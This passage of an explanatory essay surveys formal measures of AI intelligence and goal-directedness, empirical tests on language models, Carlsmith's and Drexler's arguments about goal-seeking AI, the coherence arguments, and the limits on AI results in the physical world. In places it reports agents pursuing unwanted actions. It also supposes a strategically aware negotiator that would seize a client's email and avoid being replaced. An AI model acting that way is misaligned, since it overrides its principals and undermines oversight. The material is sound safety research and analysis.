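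Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine can reorder agents, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless the choice of machine is restricted. The obvious restriction is to natural machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". Leike and Hutter describe how Markus Müller tried to rate machines by how easily they imitate one another, which failed because the ratings never settle. One could instead require short translation programs to and from an agreed machine, but the result would depend on which machine people agreed on. A machine with a dogma as simple as "do nothing" built in might also pass, because the dogma adds little to the length of the translation.

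Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Leike and Hutter discuss a modified agent, BayesExp, whose average reward approaches the best available from its current situation, whichever machine it uses. To achieve this, it has to try actions that it already expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It might also enter a trap, a situation where the best available reward is very low. Improving the agent also doesn't make the score less arbitrary.

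The objection resembles the dispute over how to weigh the domains of a jagged profile. There, a system that led in every domain came out ahead under any weights. That cannot happen here, because Leike and Hutter also prove that no policy beats another across all computable environments. For every policy, one can construct an environment that rewards it and penalizes its rivals. A clear winner is possible only on a shorter list of environments. Genewein and colleagues mention limiting the list to tasks of current or future human interest, though AIXI would then lose many of its guarantees. That loss seems acceptable for judging the threshold, since nobody needs to know how an AI would do in a world designed to make it fail.

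### Optimisation power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a measure for single results in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). List the possible outcomes, rank them by the agent's preferences, and find the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved. Then

optimisation power = −log₂(share of possible outcomes at least as preferred as the one achieved).

If only 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved, the result counts as 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the 10th power. Each additional bit halves that fraction. One in a million is about 20 bits, and one in a trillion is about 40.

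The answer depends on what one assumes would have happened otherwise. Suppose the AI in the merger negotiation gets its client the best of 1,024 possible packages of terms.

| Assumed baseline | Chance of a result this good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 packages are equally likely | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Only the 64 packages the other side would sign are possible, all equally likely | 1 in 64 | 6 bits |
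| An experienced human negotiates instead | 1 in 4 | 2 bits |

Yudkowsky's definition leaves the measure over outcomes open. A later summary of the post uses the chance that the goal would have come about without the optimiser, which could give any of the three answers. Yudkowsky points out that people tend to take their own intelligence as the baseline, so they give no credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. He used this to explain why many people said in 2008 that AI had made no progress.

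The human baseline is the relevant one for the threshold, because the figure then measures how rarely the human side would have done as well. But it cannot fall below zero, so an AI that always does slightly worse than the human gets the same 0 bits as one that always does far worse.

The size of a target is also a poor guide to how hard it is to hit. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader compares two tasks that each require 10 million bits of output. The first is to make every bit the same, which only two outputs satisfy, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. The second is to produce a music file that sounds nice. Success counts as fewer bits because far more outputs qualify, even though this task takes a composer and the first takes only a few lines of code. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for a searcher that could only guess blindly.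 It looks easy because a human sees the short program immediately. This reply defends the measure as a description of results but makes it less useful as a measure of ability.

Another reader imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next toss. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a vast structure around a star to power its checks that the coin is gone. The coin had an even chance of landing tails anyway, so the AI scores at most about 1 bit.

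In a third example, a village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and so gains more optimisation power than Einstein. This is awkward for a definition of intelligence, but less so for the threshold, which is about getting results. Yudkowsky doesn't equate intelligence with bits in a single domain either. He defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where "efficient" refers to the resources the search uses, which the formula leaves out. In a forum discussion titled *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant argues that the measure already accounts for computing, because an AI that wastes its time calculating will get worse results. That holds when the computing uses up the AI's own time or resources, but not when it runs up a large electricity bill that somebody else pays.

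### Kosoy's comparison with random policies

One can avoid the coin problem by measuring how good a plan was in expectation, instead of how things turned out. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on keeping AI in line with human intentions, defines goal-directed intelligence along these lines. For a known goal U, the basic idea is

g(π) = −log₂ P(E[U | π′] ≥ E[U | π]),

where π′ is a policy drawn at random, with simpler policies more likely to come up. If one random policy in 1,024 can be expected to do at least as well as π, then π has 10 bits of goal-directed intelligence.

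This removes the effect of luck. Winning a lottery at odds of 1 in 16 million scores about 24 bits as an outcome, but buying a ticket scores very little as a policy, because many simple policies do as well or better. The AI with the coin gets more credit than before, because very few random policies would make heads as unlikely as the AI's policy did.

If nobody knows the system's goal, someone could claim that its goal is to do exactly what it does, and any program would then count as a perfect success. Kosoy's full definition prevents this by subtracting the complexity of the goal from the score. For a given goal and starting beliefs, the score is the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as the system, minus the complexity of the goal and a penalty for unusual beliefs. The system's final score is the highest that any choice of goal and beliefs gives it. If the policy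 takes 500 bits, the goal takes 60 and the penalty is 40, the system scores 400. The goal "do exactly what this program does" would itself take about 500 bits, so the score would be close to zero.

Dogmatic beliefs are penalized in the same way, so changing the reference machine shifts the result by a limited number of bits and cannot turn the best agent into the worst. This answers much of Leike and Hutter's objection, although the shift could still reverse the ranking of two systems with similar scores.

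The definition also has a weakness. According to a comment on *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, Kosoy's overview of this research, a related measure of agency might give low scores to some programs that pursue goals very effectively. A program that tries every plan and picks the best can be very short, so it scores low if only length counts. In practice it would take far too long to run, so one version of Kosoy's definition also counts computing time and memory.

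### Efficiency relative to humans

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* takes a different approach that needs no score. It defines an efficient agent as one that never makes a mistake you can predict, with separate versions of the definition for beliefs and plans.

Epistemic efficiency concerns estimates. Let x be an AI's estimate of some quantity X, such as the cost savings from a merger, and let H be everything humans know, including the estimate itself. The AI is efficient relative to humans about X if

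E[X | H] = x.

In words, once people have heard the AI's estimate, they can do no better than adopt it. The AI may still be wrong. If it forecasts savings of $50 million, the true figure might be $30 million or $80 million, but nobody can tell in advance whether the forecast is too high or too low.

The earlier comparison with share prices applies here. A share trading at $100 will almost certainly have a different price in a year, but an ordinary investor cannot say whether $100 is too high or too low. The comparison is looser over long periods, since shares tend to rise over decades, partly because investors demand a return for taking risks. Efficiency over such periods means that nobody can predict a gain beyond the normal one.

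Instrumental efficiency is the same idea applied to plans, and Arbital's argument about predicting a superintelligence relied on it. People might find an instrumentally efficient AI's plan appalling and wish the AI had a different goal, but they cannot point out a better way to achieve the goal it has.

This notion of efficiency may be the closest formal statement of the threshold. It compares the AI directly with humans, it concerns success at real goals, and it applies domain by domain, so "nearly all domains" can mean that the AI is efficient in nearly all of them. It requires no reference machine and no count of possible outcomes. According to Arbital, an AI that was efficient relative to human civilisation could use any tactic a human can think of and anticipate any tactic a human has thought of.

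Efficiency differs from the threshold in two ways. It allows ties, since a perfect tic-tac-toe player is efficient but does no better than a careful child, whereas the threshold requires a lead wherever a lead is possible. Efficiency is also stricter in one respect, because it rules out errors that people can predict. Suppose an AI gets better terms than human dealmakers in 95 percent of mergers but always underestimates how long regulators will take. It outperforms people at negotiation, yet anyone who has noticed the error can correct its forecasts, and an opponent could exploit it. So an AI could cross the threshold without being efficient. Arbital treats efficiency as sufficient for these tactical abilities but not necessary. The definition still leaves open which humans to compare the AI with, because a thousand analysts working for a year might find an error that one analyst would miss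 in an afternoon.

### Applying the measures to real systems

Researchers can estimate a version of the Legg-Hutter score by sampling. Legg and Hutter suggest generating random programs, using each as an environment, and weighting the agent's results by the length of the program. They would replace K with a computable measure that also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo had already built a usable test on this principle, the C-Test, and tried it on people. Its questions are letter sequences of known complexity. For example, "a, d, g, j" continues with "m" and has a complexity of 9, while "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" continues with "g" and has a complexity of 12. But the C-Test covers only passive prediction. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) addresses the harder case of agents that act, and warns that turning the definition into a practical test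 is not straightforward.

Such tests sample short random programs, so they can compare learning algorithms without favoring agents trained on internet text. For the same reason, they are a poor test of a modern language model, whose usefulness comes largely from the text it was trained on. They also leave out real-world tasks such as negotiating a merger.

The original score also leaves out how long an agent takes to think. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) argues that with unlimited memory and time, a large model could solve any task by brute force, without insight or even learning, so time is the quantity to optimise. Legg and Hutter deliberately excluded computing resources from their measure. They say a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Their choice is defensible for a definition of intelligence, but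 not for judging whether an AI can beat people in the world, because a slow agent can miss an offer or lose to a faster competitor.

People can measure optimisation power when they can list the outcomes and agree on a baseline, as in a board game or a simulated auction. Nobody can list the outcomes for a real company, and Yudkowsky accepts that exact calculation is impossible for the vast majority of real-world problems. For those problems, the measure is an ideal to approximate. Kosoy's definition has the same problem, since nobody can search all the policies that might match a given AI.

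Efficiency is the easiest of these ideas to test. Researchers can collect an AI's forecasts, let people adjust them, and check whether the adjusted versions are more accurate on new cases. They can also ask experts to improve the AI's plans, then try both versions in a simulation or a small market. If the AI's cost estimates are 12 percent too low year after year, it is not yet efficient at estimating costs. Finding no such error is weaker evidence, because the experts may not have looked hard enough or the cases may have been too easy to expose it.

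## What makes a system goal-seeking

The Legg-Hutter score and optimisation power measure how well a system achieves a goal. They do not separate its ability from its goal-directedness, the degree to which its behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcome. If two AI systems are equally able to negotiate a merger, the more goal-directed one might check every clause, ask for missing accounts and reopen the price when new debts come to light, while the other might draft a decent offer and stop.

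It also matters where a goal comes from. If a banker tells a system to get the best price and then asks for a summary of the day's news, a system with no other goals will write the summary and leave the merger alone. If it slants the summary to favour the deal, it has carried the earlier goal into the new task. Joseph Carlsmith (2021) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a system can plan towards an objective when given a task but have no objective between tasks. A system could cross the threshold with either kind of goal, but withdrawing an instruction is much easier than retraining a system.

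### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to decide whether a system has goals without first settling what goes on inside it. We take what he called the intentional stance when we predict a system's behaviour from the beliefs and desires we attribute to it. He argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system to the extent that this helps us predict it. A chess player who knows nothing about programming can predict that an engine will recapture when its queen is taken, by assuming it is trying to win. We can also think of a thermostat as wanting the room at 20 degrees, but that adds very little to knowing that a switch closes when the temperature drops.

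On this account, a system can be more or less goal-seeking. But the usefulness of describing a system by its goals depends on the observer, since someone who could trace every step of the engine's calculations would not need to mention goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by always comparing the goal-based prediction with a random guess. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better the prediction becomes when we assume that the system pursues a particular goal.

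In their example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and moves towards it 80 percent of the time. The calculation has five steps.

1. Choose a decision and a goal to test. Here the decision is whether to go left or right, and the goal is worth +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.
2. Work out how a mouse with this goal would behave at every level of competence. For each level, assume that its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible (this is the "maximum entropy" part), so that the prediction rests on nothing except the goal and the level. The result is P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), where β is 0 for a mouse that moves at random and grows as the mouse becomes more reliable.
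3. Find the β that best predicts the actual mouse. It is ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives a probability of 0.8.
4. Score the prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50.
5. Subtract the score of a random guess, which is ln 0.5, or about −0.69.

So the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because the best β is then half as large. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because an aversion to cheese predicts behaviour just as well as a liking for it.

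If nobody knows the system's goal, one can score the system against a set of possible goals and take the highest score. The set must exclude goals about the system's own actions, or every predictable system would get the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues tested both the stated-goal score and the search on a simulated agent that had to reach a target on a small grid without falling off a cliff. When they made the target larger, the agent's score for the stated goal fell, even though it still played perfectly, because more policies would now succeed by accident. The score from the search stayed higher because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the target, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better.

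MEG is therefore best treated as evidence of goal-directedness, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. A low score may only mean that the researchers left out what the system is pursuing. The measure also doesn't separate goal-directedness from ability. A mouse that heads the wrong way a fifth of the time because its nose is blocked scores 0.19, the same as a healthy mouse that is only mildly interested in cheese.

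### How fully a model uses its abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with the blocked nose by comparing a model with what it could have achieved itself. Their measure is

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random),

where R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_able is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's skill at measuring would allow 17 cm, and it actually builds 16.5 cm. Its score is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. A model that measured badly, could manage only 16 cm and did build 16 cm would score 1.

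To estimate R_able, Everitt and colleagues first tested each model on the separate parts of a task. In the tower task, the blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and a model could measure them any number of times, though each reading was off by about 10 percent. The researchers asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated building 10,000 towers with errors of that size, always picking the two blocks that seemed tallest.

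In another task, the model was told the blocks' heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted the work. The last task combined all of this with measuring. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025.

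Most models failed to use their full abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. No model built the two towers perfectly when interrupted, but these two did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building when that was all it had to do, but no better than the others at the larger task, so it got a lower goal-directedness score.

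The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers measured how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the tower task when encouraged to "really go for it", though still well short of its abilities, and it did worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

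Everitt and colleagues read the models' logs and found that the models nearly always knew how to approach the whole task. This makes it less likely that low scores reflect a weak ability to put the steps together. However, in three of the four tasks, some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best one. The models may also have been pursuing a different goal. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. The test covers only the goal in the prompt, so it cannot distinguish a lack of goal-directedness from a competing goal that came from training. The models are also old, and their scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The method still shows that, in practice, a model can have the abilities a goal requires without fully using them to pursue it.

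Other models have had the opposite fault of pursuing tasks they should have questioned. *Just Do It!?*, a 2025 study of agents that operate ordinary computer programs, gave them tasks such as setting aside 20,000 gigabytes of disk space on a machine with far less. On average, the agents set out to do the task in 80.8 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, at 63.3 percent, and carried the unwanted action through in 38.9 percent. This is compatible with the results on block towers, because an agent can be careless about doing a job well and also fail to notice that it shouldn't be doing the job at all.

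*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a successor to these tests that also looks inside the model. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way through mazes on grids 7 to 15 squares wide. The model made more mistakes as the grids got larger and the walls denser, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. If a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, now useless, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key.

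Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its tendency to go for keys is more like a habit than a goal, but it shows that training can leave a model with tendencies that the user's instruction does not override.

They also trained small networks to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were blurry, but they usually put the model and its destination within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been correct on the reconstructed map. Many of its errors may therefore have come from trying to reach the destination with an inaccurate map. Some of the matches must be coincidences, since there are only four possible moves. It is also unclear whether the model relies on this map, because altering its internal activity at a single layer did not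 change its moves.

### Planning and strategic awareness

The experiments measure how strongly a system pursues a goal, but a system that strongly pursues a goal in a maze can still be harmless. Carlsmith begins a longer argument about catastrophe by listing three properties that would together make an AI's pursuit of goals a serious matter.

The first is advanced capability, meaning the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or business and military strategy. This is narrower than the threshold, because a system that beat everyone at hacking and persuasion but couldn't diagnose an illness would still count as having advanced capability.

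Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. In the merger, a system with advanced capability alone might value both companies better than any analyst and leave the rest to the bankers. With agentic planning, it would work out which concession to offer first, predict the reply and prepare for a refusal. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo as an agentic planner, but not a thermostat or a ball rolling downhill. A model that merely writes an excellent business plan doesn't count either, unless it chose the words to advance an objective of its own. A system doesn't need a single fixed goal or long-term aims to meet the definition, and one that can only answer questions could still qualify.

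Strategic awareness adds an understanding of power. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo lacks this awareness because it models only the game of Go. A strategically aware negotiator might notice that controlling the client's email would help it get better terms, and that being replaced halfway through would stop it from getting any.

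A system could hardly outperform people at politics or business without strategic awareness, though this isn't part of the threshold's definition. Negotiators, for example, have to understand who can block a deal, and a system that understands this about other people has most of what it needs to understand its own position.

### Does breadth bring goal-seeking with it?

Carlsmith gives several reasons to doubt that developers will build broadly superhuman systems that only answer questions and pursue no goals.

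Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness. Creating a profitable product or running a series of experiments means choosing actions by their likely consequences, often in situations too new for trial and error. When the AI-run company from the opening example finds in its fourth month that customers are not coming back, instructions written in the first month will not contain the remedy. Buyers also tend to want results rather than advice. Carlsmith quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who observes that people using a map program would rather be at their destination without having to drive than get good directions.

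Training also encourages planning. If developers reward a model whenever its program passes a set of tests, they strengthen whatever led to the success, including planning ahead and trying again after a failure. Carlsmith adds that planning might develop even in a system trained for something as passive as predicting text, and that its developers might be unable to tell. This is better evidence that AI will be good at planning than that it will have lasting goals of its own, since a model can learn to plan for whatever task it receives.

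Carlsmith cautions that people have often wrongly assumed a machine would need the same abilities that humans use for a task. Self-driving cars, for example, work with little understanding of what is happening around them beyond the road.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler describes how AI could become broadly superhuman without becoming a single goal-seeking agent. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, people can use many AI systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a text, designing an aircraft part or predicting whether people would approve of a plan. One of the services is to develop new services, so the whole collection can eventually perform any task at a superhuman level.

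Translation is Drexler's main example. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another, and then its task would be done. Acquiring money or avoiding being switched off would not help it translate. Drexler expects further improvement to make such a system narrower rather than more ambitious, because developers who care about cost will remove whatever the job doesn't need.

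Drexler also argues that there is little reason to build one general agent if services can do everything it could. No single job requires every ability, and people can test separate services, replace them, or use one to find faults in another's work. Even if each service were perfectly rational, a collection of them would not automatically behave like one agent, because their aims may conflict and there is no standard way to combine them.

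The main reply is that people can connect narrow systems so that they act as one agent. Carlsmith imagines replacing a chief executive with four programs. One generates plans, another predicts how much each plan would earn, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider it legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other systems. Together the programs pursue profit, though none of them does so alone. A human could do one of the steps as a check, but companies would be under pressure to remove the human if this slowed the process.

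Drexler largely accepts this. *Reframing Superintelligence* says that services could be combined into something equivalent to a general agent, that agent-like behaviour might also emerge from them by accident, and that no clear line separates safe arrangements from unsafe ones. It also predicts that somebody will build general agents unless others actively prevent it. So the two sides disagree more about what people will have reason to build than about what is possible.

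On that point, events since 2019 have mostly gone against Drexler. The leading companies have trained general models and turned them into agents instead of assembling a separate service for each job. Translating a 500,000-line program in under two weeks is a bounded task, as Drexler would want, but it involves a great deal of planning and correction. Drexler's model holds up better on lasting goals. Most agents still work on a task a user has set and stop when it is done, so broad ability has so far led to much more planning than pursuit of independent goals.

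### The coherence argument

There is also a more theoretical argument that any sufficiently advanced system will be goal-directed, whatever its buyers want. It starts from the fact that inconsistent preferences can cost money. Suppose an AI that manages a company's property prefers an office in Paris to one in Rome, Rome to Madrid, and Madrid to Paris, and will pay $1,000 for each move to an office it prefers. If the office starts in Paris, a clever agent can get the AI to move it to Madrid, then to Rome, then back to Paris. The AI has then paid $3,000 to end up where it began, and the agent can repeat the cycle.

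A system can rule out losses of this kind by ranking its options consistently. Adding a few conditions about how it treats risk leads to a famous theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a system's preferences satisfy the conditions, there is a utility function U, which gives every outcome x a number, such that the system always chooses the option with the highest expected utility:

E[U] = Σ p(x) × U(x),

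where p(x) is the probability of outcome x under that option. The coherence argument then reasons that people will not be able to exploit an advanced AI, so it will act as if it were maximising expected utility, and will therefore pursue some goal consistently and very effectively.

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects to the last step. Any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let

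U(h, a) = 1 if the system does in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Any behaviour maximises some utility function. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Katja Grace, 2021) illustrates this objection with a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. The creature is a perfect maximiser if it values making exactly those twitches. Likewise, the property manager might have wanted to move from Paris to Madrid to Rome and back, in which case nobody cheated it. Drexler makes the related point that a system that never does anything also satisfies the theorem's conditions.

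If U depends only on outcomes such as money or market share, and not on the exact sequence of events, then the property manager really is wasting money. But this restriction assumes that the system cares about outcomes, which is most of what the argument was meant to prove. For the same reason, MEG leaves out goals about the system's own actions, and Vanessa Kosoy's definition penalises complicated goals.

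Grace accepts Shah's logic but thinks that coherence can make some behaviour more likely even if it rules none out, because what matters is the preferences a system actually has, not those an observer could invent for it. Grace imagines an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by switching to an evenings-only membership. The owner now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. An observer could suppose that the assistant wants this exact sequence of deals. But if it actually wants its owner to have both a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change, and its developers have a reason to change it. Competition from less wasteful assistants would also favour that change.

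Grace expects such corrections to make systems more goal-directed overall, since a system that stops working against itself has more effect on the world. But nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans still have inconsistent preferences after hundreds of thousands of years, and the pressure may not apply at all to a system without anything like preferences.

The theorem describes how a system that already cares about outcomes would have to choose in order to avoid waste, and it gives some reason to expect such systems to become more consistent over time. So it cannot show that advanced AI will have goals, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness. The case that AI will care about outcomes at all has to rest on how developers train it and what buyers ask for.

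Consistency within a task also doesn't guarantee one goal across all tasks. A forum post titled *is strong coherence anti natural* contends that humans and animals have no single fixed utility function, and that their values influence decisions more in some contexts than in others, most strongly in situations like those in which they learned them. An AI that developed this way might pursue a goal relentlessly while negotiating a merger but not pursue it at all when someone asks for the news.

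## What turns cognitive ability into results in the world

A system can have great cognitive ability and be strongly directed at a goal, yet still fail to achieve it, because results also depend on time, materials and other people. This is easier to see with a goal such as bringing a new heart drug to patients, where much of the work happens in laboratories, factories and hospitals, than with the merger negotiation, which is mostly talk.

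### From an idea to a drug

Suppose a system past the threshold takes on this job and begins by working out what causes the disease. It can read every published study and may notice a connection that specialists missed, but it cannot deduce facts that nobody has measured. If no one knows whether blocking a certain protein helps human hearts, someone has to test it.

Next the system plans how to test its ten candidate molecules, one of which works. A full trial of each costs $50 million, so testing all ten would cost $500 million. A good planner might first devise a laboratory test that costs $1 million per molecule and rules out six of the nine failures. Screening all ten and running full trials on the remaining four would cost $210 million. If none of the ten worked, no testing plan could find a working molecule among them.

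The system also needs money, a laboratory, a regulator's permission and hundreds or thousands of volunteers. Better thinking produces a stronger case for investors and a trial that patients find easier to join, but it doesn't give the system legal authority to sign contracts, and patients can still refuse. Somebody then has to make the drug. A chemist may find a recipe with five steps instead of twelve, but the factory still needs raw materials, energy and time, which Genewein and colleagues count among the limits on any ASI.

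After that comes the wait for results. Suppose that 10 percent of patients die within two years without the drug, and 8 percent with it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual standard of proof, each half of the trial needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients, where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. That comes to about 3,200. If the AI designed a better drug that cut deaths to 5 percent, about 430 would be enough. Better thinking would make the trial much smaller and cheaper, but doctors would still have to follow each patient for two years.

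If the drug turns out to damage the liver, the AI works out why and changes the molecule. An ordinary team might need five rounds of correction and the AI only two. At three years a round, the AI would take six years instead of fifteen.

Thinking faster helps much less than needing fewer rounds. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time, and an AI does it s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

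1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If thinking takes up four years of a ten-year project, an AI that thinks 1,000 times faster would finish in just over six years, or about 1.67 times as fast. Even instant thinking would barely shorten the project further, as long as the AI runs the same experiments people would.

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows how much longer manufacturing and testing can take than design. The company and its partners in the U.S. government settled on the vaccine's genetic sequence on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. They could move so quickly because they had years of earlier research to draw on. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Manufacturing and testing took up nearly all of the eleven months in between, and the main trial, with 30,000 participants, couldn't produce a result until enough of them had caught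 the disease.

### Advantages that grow with computing power

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems over brains, all of which increase with more or faster computing. In the drug project, they might look like this:

| Advantage | Example |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | The system reads several books in seconds. |
| Processing speed | It compares more molecules in a day, by thinking faster or along many lines at once. |
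| Memory | It keeps thousands of trial reports in view while designing a new trial. |
| Independence from any one machine | It moves to a newer computer and carries on. |
| Exact copying | One copy learns the chemistry, and a thousand more start work with the same knowledge. |
| Shared experience | When one copy learns something from a failed experiment, all the others can learn it too. |

Faster computers also help human scientists, but a human scientist still reads and talks at the old speed, so the gap widens.

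Some of these advantages have drawbacks. A thousand identical copies may all make the same mistake. Shared records can mislead a system about cause and effect. If doctors give the strongest drug to the sickest patients, a copy that only reads the records may conclude that the drug kills people. Genewein and colleagues add that digital systems must convert signals to interact with the physical world, and that analogue computing could in principle use less energy.

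### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026 is the clearest case so far of many agents achieving one difficult goal. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. It set an unreleased model to work on all the Millennium problems that were still open, and on a few other problems. About 88 hours later, agents had a proof for Navier–Stokes. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

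Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) puts the number of agents at 10,000. If all of them ran the whole time, they did about 100 years of nonstop work (880,000 hours) in less than four days. They sent one another 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Work on the other problems used another 170 billion tokens.

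*OpenAI 攻克千禧难题？*, a reporter's reconstruction in the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网, describes how so many agents could be useful at once. The proof builds a spinning column of fluid that gets thinner and faster until the speed at its core becomes infinite. Joining this column to the calm fluid around it leaves an error, which small, rapid ripples have to cancel. The parts depend on one another, so a change that repaired one often broke another, and the damage might show up only dozens of steps later. Some agents searched for suitable shapes while others tried different settings or looked for why a route had failed, and each failure ruled out part of the search for the other agents.

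This method works well only if there is an easy and reliable way to recognise success. If each of 10,000 attempts at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, about ten will be right, and the chance that none is right is less than 1 in 20,000. A proof checker would find the ten. A human expert who accepts every correct answer but also 1 percent of the wrong ones would accept about 110 answers, of which 100 are wrong. In mathematics, more attempts would then leave people with more proofs to read. In medicine, someone would have to test 110 drugs on patients to find the ten that work.

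A checker also makes it safe to divide the work. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains that mathematicians can break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together, confident that every piece is correct. The agents doing the work don't need to trust one another, and nobody needs to understand the whole proof before accepting it. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) describes an extreme case from November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis obtained with the company's Claude model. The AI's written draft was 250,000 pages long, which would take almost three years to read at two minutes a page, eight hours a day.

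The Navier–Stokes run also avoided most of the obstacles in the drug project. The agents needed no materials, volunteers or permits, and a failed attempt wasted only computing time and harmed nobody. The computing is also likely to get cheaper. Willison estimates that the tokens for all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed AI task to fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends hold, which would bring the same work below $4,000 in six years. The cost of following heart patients for two years is not falling at a comparable rate.

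How much the agents relied on human ideas is disputed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on the problem for almost a year with the help of AI, including OpenAI's coding tool, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before it was released. At the time, the company could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. The run is therefore strong evidence that agents can complete a very hard proof, but weaker evidence that they can find the initial approach without human guidance.

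The proof has also changed little outside mathematics so far. According to Chris Combs, a professor of aerospace engineering cited by Leiphone (雷峰网), the proof does not provide a general way to calculate how fluids move and would make no immediate difference to engineers who simulate them.

### Limits on prediction and action

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors of measurement grow until a forecast is worthless. If errors double every d days, a forecast stays useful for about

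T = d × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error).

If forecast errors double every two days, measuring the atmosphere 1,000 times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. A better forecaster can get closer to this limit but can't get past it without better measurements. Genewein and colleagues mention economies and societies, along with the weather, as systems that may be too complex to simulate accurately. An AI might negotiate a merger very well and still fail to foresee a recession that ruins the new company five years later.

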